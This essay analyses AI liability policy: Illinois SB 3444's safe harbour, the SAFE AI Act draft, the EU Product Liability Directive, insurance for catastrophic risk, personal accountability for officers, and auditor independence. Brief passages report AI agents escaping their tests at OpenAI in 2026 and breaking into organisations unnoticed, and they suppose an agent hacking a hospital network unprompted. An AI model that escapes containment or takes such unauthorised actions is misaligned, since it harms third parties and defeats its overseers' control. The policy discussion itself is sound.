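The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would have moved much of the remaining risk from AI developers to their victims. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It applied to "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

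A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a report summarising its risk assessments when it released the model.

The bill listed subjects for the protocol to cover but set no standard of safety. The developer would choose its own tests and danger thresholds and could redact trade secrets. A developer that foresaw no material difference in risk from a model it had already evaluated would not have to publish anything. The second condition also applied only until release, so a developer that then ignored its own monitoring plan could keep its protection unless a court found it reckless. Under *Wyeth*, by contrast, the manufacturer's duty continues as it learns more.

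Protection also began only when the harm became very large. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer would normally owe $5 million for each person its AI agent seriously injured. It would owe $495 million for 99 victims but nothing for 100.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (PPC Land, citing Wired). That is a reasonable argument for common rules, but such rules don't have to include immunity. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

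Two law professors told Munis that the bill required too little. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected to giving companies near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. California already required large developers to publish similar documents, so the Illinois bill would have blocked many lawsuits while producing little new information.

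The bill's sponsor, Bill Cunningham, told Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22 with no recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted its audit law, SB 315, instead. That law gives injured people no new right to sue, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes, but it leaves their existing rights in place.

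OpenAI also changed its position. Its June blueprint for federal law accepted liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that the blueprint relies on this one sentence to give its other duties consequences, and that nobody had yet turned it into a workable standard.

### The best case for letting compliance block lawsuits

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes a stronger argument for legal protection than OpenAI's. It assumes that courts make mistakes, so even a safe firm may have to pay after an accident. It also assumes that firms often capture only part of the benefit they create, so the fear of lawsuits can stop a project that would benefit society overall.

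Let *b* be a project's benefit to society, *e* the part of that benefit the firm can't capture, *c* the cost of any precautions, *L* the firm's expected payments in court, and *H* the expected harm. The firm goes ahead if *b* − *e* − *c* − *L* is above zero, while society gains if *b* − *c* − *H* is above zero.

In an invented example, a power plant would be worth $100 million to society, of which the firm would earn $8 million. The design is safe, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of harm, and no precaution would reduce that chance. Expected harm is $20 million, so society gains $80 million if the firm builds. But courts would wrongly blame the firm for half of such accidents, so it expects to pay $10 million in damages and lose $2 million. If it instead spent $9 million on useless precautions to satisfy the court, it would lose $1 million. It loses money either way, so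 it doesn't build. If a regulator can certify the design and certification blocks lawsuits, the firm builds and society gains the $80 million.

Regulators make mistakes too. Suppose the regulator certifies an unsafe design with a 4% chance of the same accident. Expected harm is now $80 million, so the plant is worth building even without precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that full protection from liability is best in this case. But if the accident would do $4 billion of harm, the unsafe plant costs society $160 million on average, more than it is worth. Compliance should then reduce the damages a firm pays but not remove them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit some drugs with very high social benefits, but not cars or aircraft.

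The argument could apply to an AI tool that detects cancer, if the tool did so much good that even a carelessly made version was better than none. The argument is much weaker for the harms in SB 3444. A model worth $10 billion to society would be worse than no model if carelessness left more than a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The theory also needs a regulator that can tell safe products from unsafe ones, but the bill's main route to protection had no such regulator and relied on documents the developer wrote. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also set aside the problem of firms too poor to pay damages, which matters most for the largest disasters.

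### Rules that keep the developer liable

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, combines strong checks with liability. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November 2026 and draft text on December 2. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

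Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital network without being told to, and 120 patients are seriously injured. Under SB 3444, a developer that had been careless but not reckless would have owed them nothing, whereas the SAFE draft would make the developer responsible for the agent's actions even if the model had passed the government's tests. The draft's wording fits agents that act on their own better than deliberate misuse, because when an attacker gets weapons advice from a model, the attacker takes the harmful action.

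The sponsors call their standards "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger ones (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the timing the draft's biggest problem. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

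Other members of Congress want to clarify liability separately. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The White House also favours lawsuits over new rules, but *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt current law covers rogue agents. For example, computer-crime laws generally require intent, and perhaps nobody intended the break-in.

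California's SB 813 began closer to the Illinois approach. An early version, from 2025, let developers use certification from an approved private body as a defence against claims for injury or property damage, so a developer could have gained legal protection by choosing a lenient certifier. The bill later changed. When OpenAI endorsed it on September 9, 2026, it had passed the legislature and was on its way to Governor Newsom. Lehane describes it as a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, and mentions no defence against lawsuits.

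The EU has chosen to keep manufacturers liable after sale. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, makes the manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software can become defective through an update or the lack of a needed safety update, as long as the manufacturer still controls it. A company that has stopped maintaining such a product can't defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when sold.

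Under the directive, courts presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question. Even if the product met every rule, the victim can still try to show a defect. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, so the hospital in the example could not recover its own losses. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence. Developers of frontier models might often use this defence, since they are still discovering how the models fail. If a country misses the deadline, victims there must rely largely on its old law, because a directive doesn't normally bind private companies by itself.

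| Rule | Who must act after the checks | Who pays for the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| *Wyeth*, brand-name drugs | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if its warning was inadequate |
| *Mensing*, generic drugs | The brand-name manufacturer while it remains, and the FDA | Mostly the patient |
| American nuclear plants | The operator | The operators, up to about $16 billion |
| SB 3444, not enacted | The developer, but protection doesn't depend on it | The victims, unless the developer was reckless |
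| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer, with government evaluators inside | The developer, for unintended actions against third parties |
| EU directive | The manufacturer, while it controls the software | The manufacturer, if the product was defective |

### When the harm is too large or nobody can trace it

All these rules are less effective when the responsible firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. A $50 million safeguard that halved this chance would save the public $100 million a year on average, but it would save the developer only $10 million, because the developer can't lose more than it is worth.

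Compulsory insurance could make the safeguard worth buying. If the developer had to carry $100 billion of cover and the insurer charged the expected cost, the safeguard would cut the yearly premium from $100 million to $50 million. The developer would also save $10 million on its own exposure, for a total of $60 million. But this works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard reduces the risk. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, the incentive would stay at $10 million.

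Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that requiring insurance would push insurers to work out how large the risks are. They may find this difficult because they have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on. Cover of $100 billion is also several times what the whole American nuclear industry has pooled, and five frontier developers in a similar pool would each have to pledge $20 billion. A pool would give each developer a reason to press the others to be careful, and they have almost no such reason now. Weil said in the same Politico report that nuclear insurance works alongside well-understood safety rules. He warned that governments would be giving up on reducing the risk if they covered the largest AI losses without such rules.

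Weil proposes a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would impose extra damages for a small accident that could have been an enormous one. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of harm in an incident that had a 1% chance of doing $100 billion more, which the developer could never have paid. The expected additional harm was $1 billion, so the court would add about $1 billion to the award. The developer then pays for the risk of disaster while it still has money. But a judge or jury must estimate the 1%, and if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the extra damages will be too.

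Victims also have to know whom to sue, and some of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 did not notice the break-ins. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with explosives, where the company pays for accidents however careful it was. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to identify the company.

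Drug law offers one way to assign liability when victims can't tell whose product harmed them. Many women whose mothers had taken the hormone DES during pregnancy developed cancer decades later and couldn't find out which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them collect damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share, unless a company could prove it hadn't made the pills in question. This was fair because the pills were essentially identical. AI models differ, so the same rule would make a careful developer pay for harm from a careless competitor's model and weaken its reason to be careful. Better records of what each agent does would help more than dividing liability by market share.

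Open-weight models raise both problems, because the developer may not know who runs the copies and the person running one may own very little. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a state bill that would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or altered version for five years after release. This would place liability on the only party likely to have both money and detailed knowledge of the model. But the developer couldn't recall the copies, so it could realistically limit the risk only by testing more before release or by not releasing the model. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, reports the objection that strict liability could hold back open-source AI.

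### Making one person answerable

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fines and damages, but they seldom know what its engineers saw. The law can instead make a named officer personally answerable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after FDA inspectors repeatedly found rodents in its warehouses. Park said he had relied on dependable subordinates. The court held that an executive with the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation could be guilty without having taken part in it, unless the executive was powerless to prevent it. Park was fined $250, but a criminal record matters more to most executives than the money.

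British banks have had a more systematic version since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Writing the statements can reveal a task that nobody is responsible for. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, several teams each had part of the evidence that agents were escaping their tests. An officer personally answerable for containing those tests would have had a strong reason to demand all the evidence.

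Such an officer must also be able to stop a test or a release over the chief executive's objection. Otherwise, the officer can be blamed for decisions they had no power to prevent. Personal penalties can encourage self-protection, because a manager who will have to prove they took "reasonable steps" may spend more time documenting meetings than looking for problems.

### Auditors that the firm does not choose

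Outside auditors can check on the firm and its officers, but a firm that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways:

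- The regulator's scheme assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

The ordinary audits missed most violations. Auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly where the factory had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors.

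Factories with independent auditors also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, and the worst polluters cut the most. More accurate outside checks therefore led firms to take more care. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the higher fee, the repeat measurements or the bonuses.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would adopt only part of this design. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Anthropic's June framework, which proposed a system for assigning evaluators, is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

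Repeat measurements would be harder to carry out for AI. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. A second team could still rerun a developer's tests of biological or hacking ability, with the same access as the first team, and compare the scores. Assigning auditors at random requires enough qualified auditors, and few organisations can assess a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry would.
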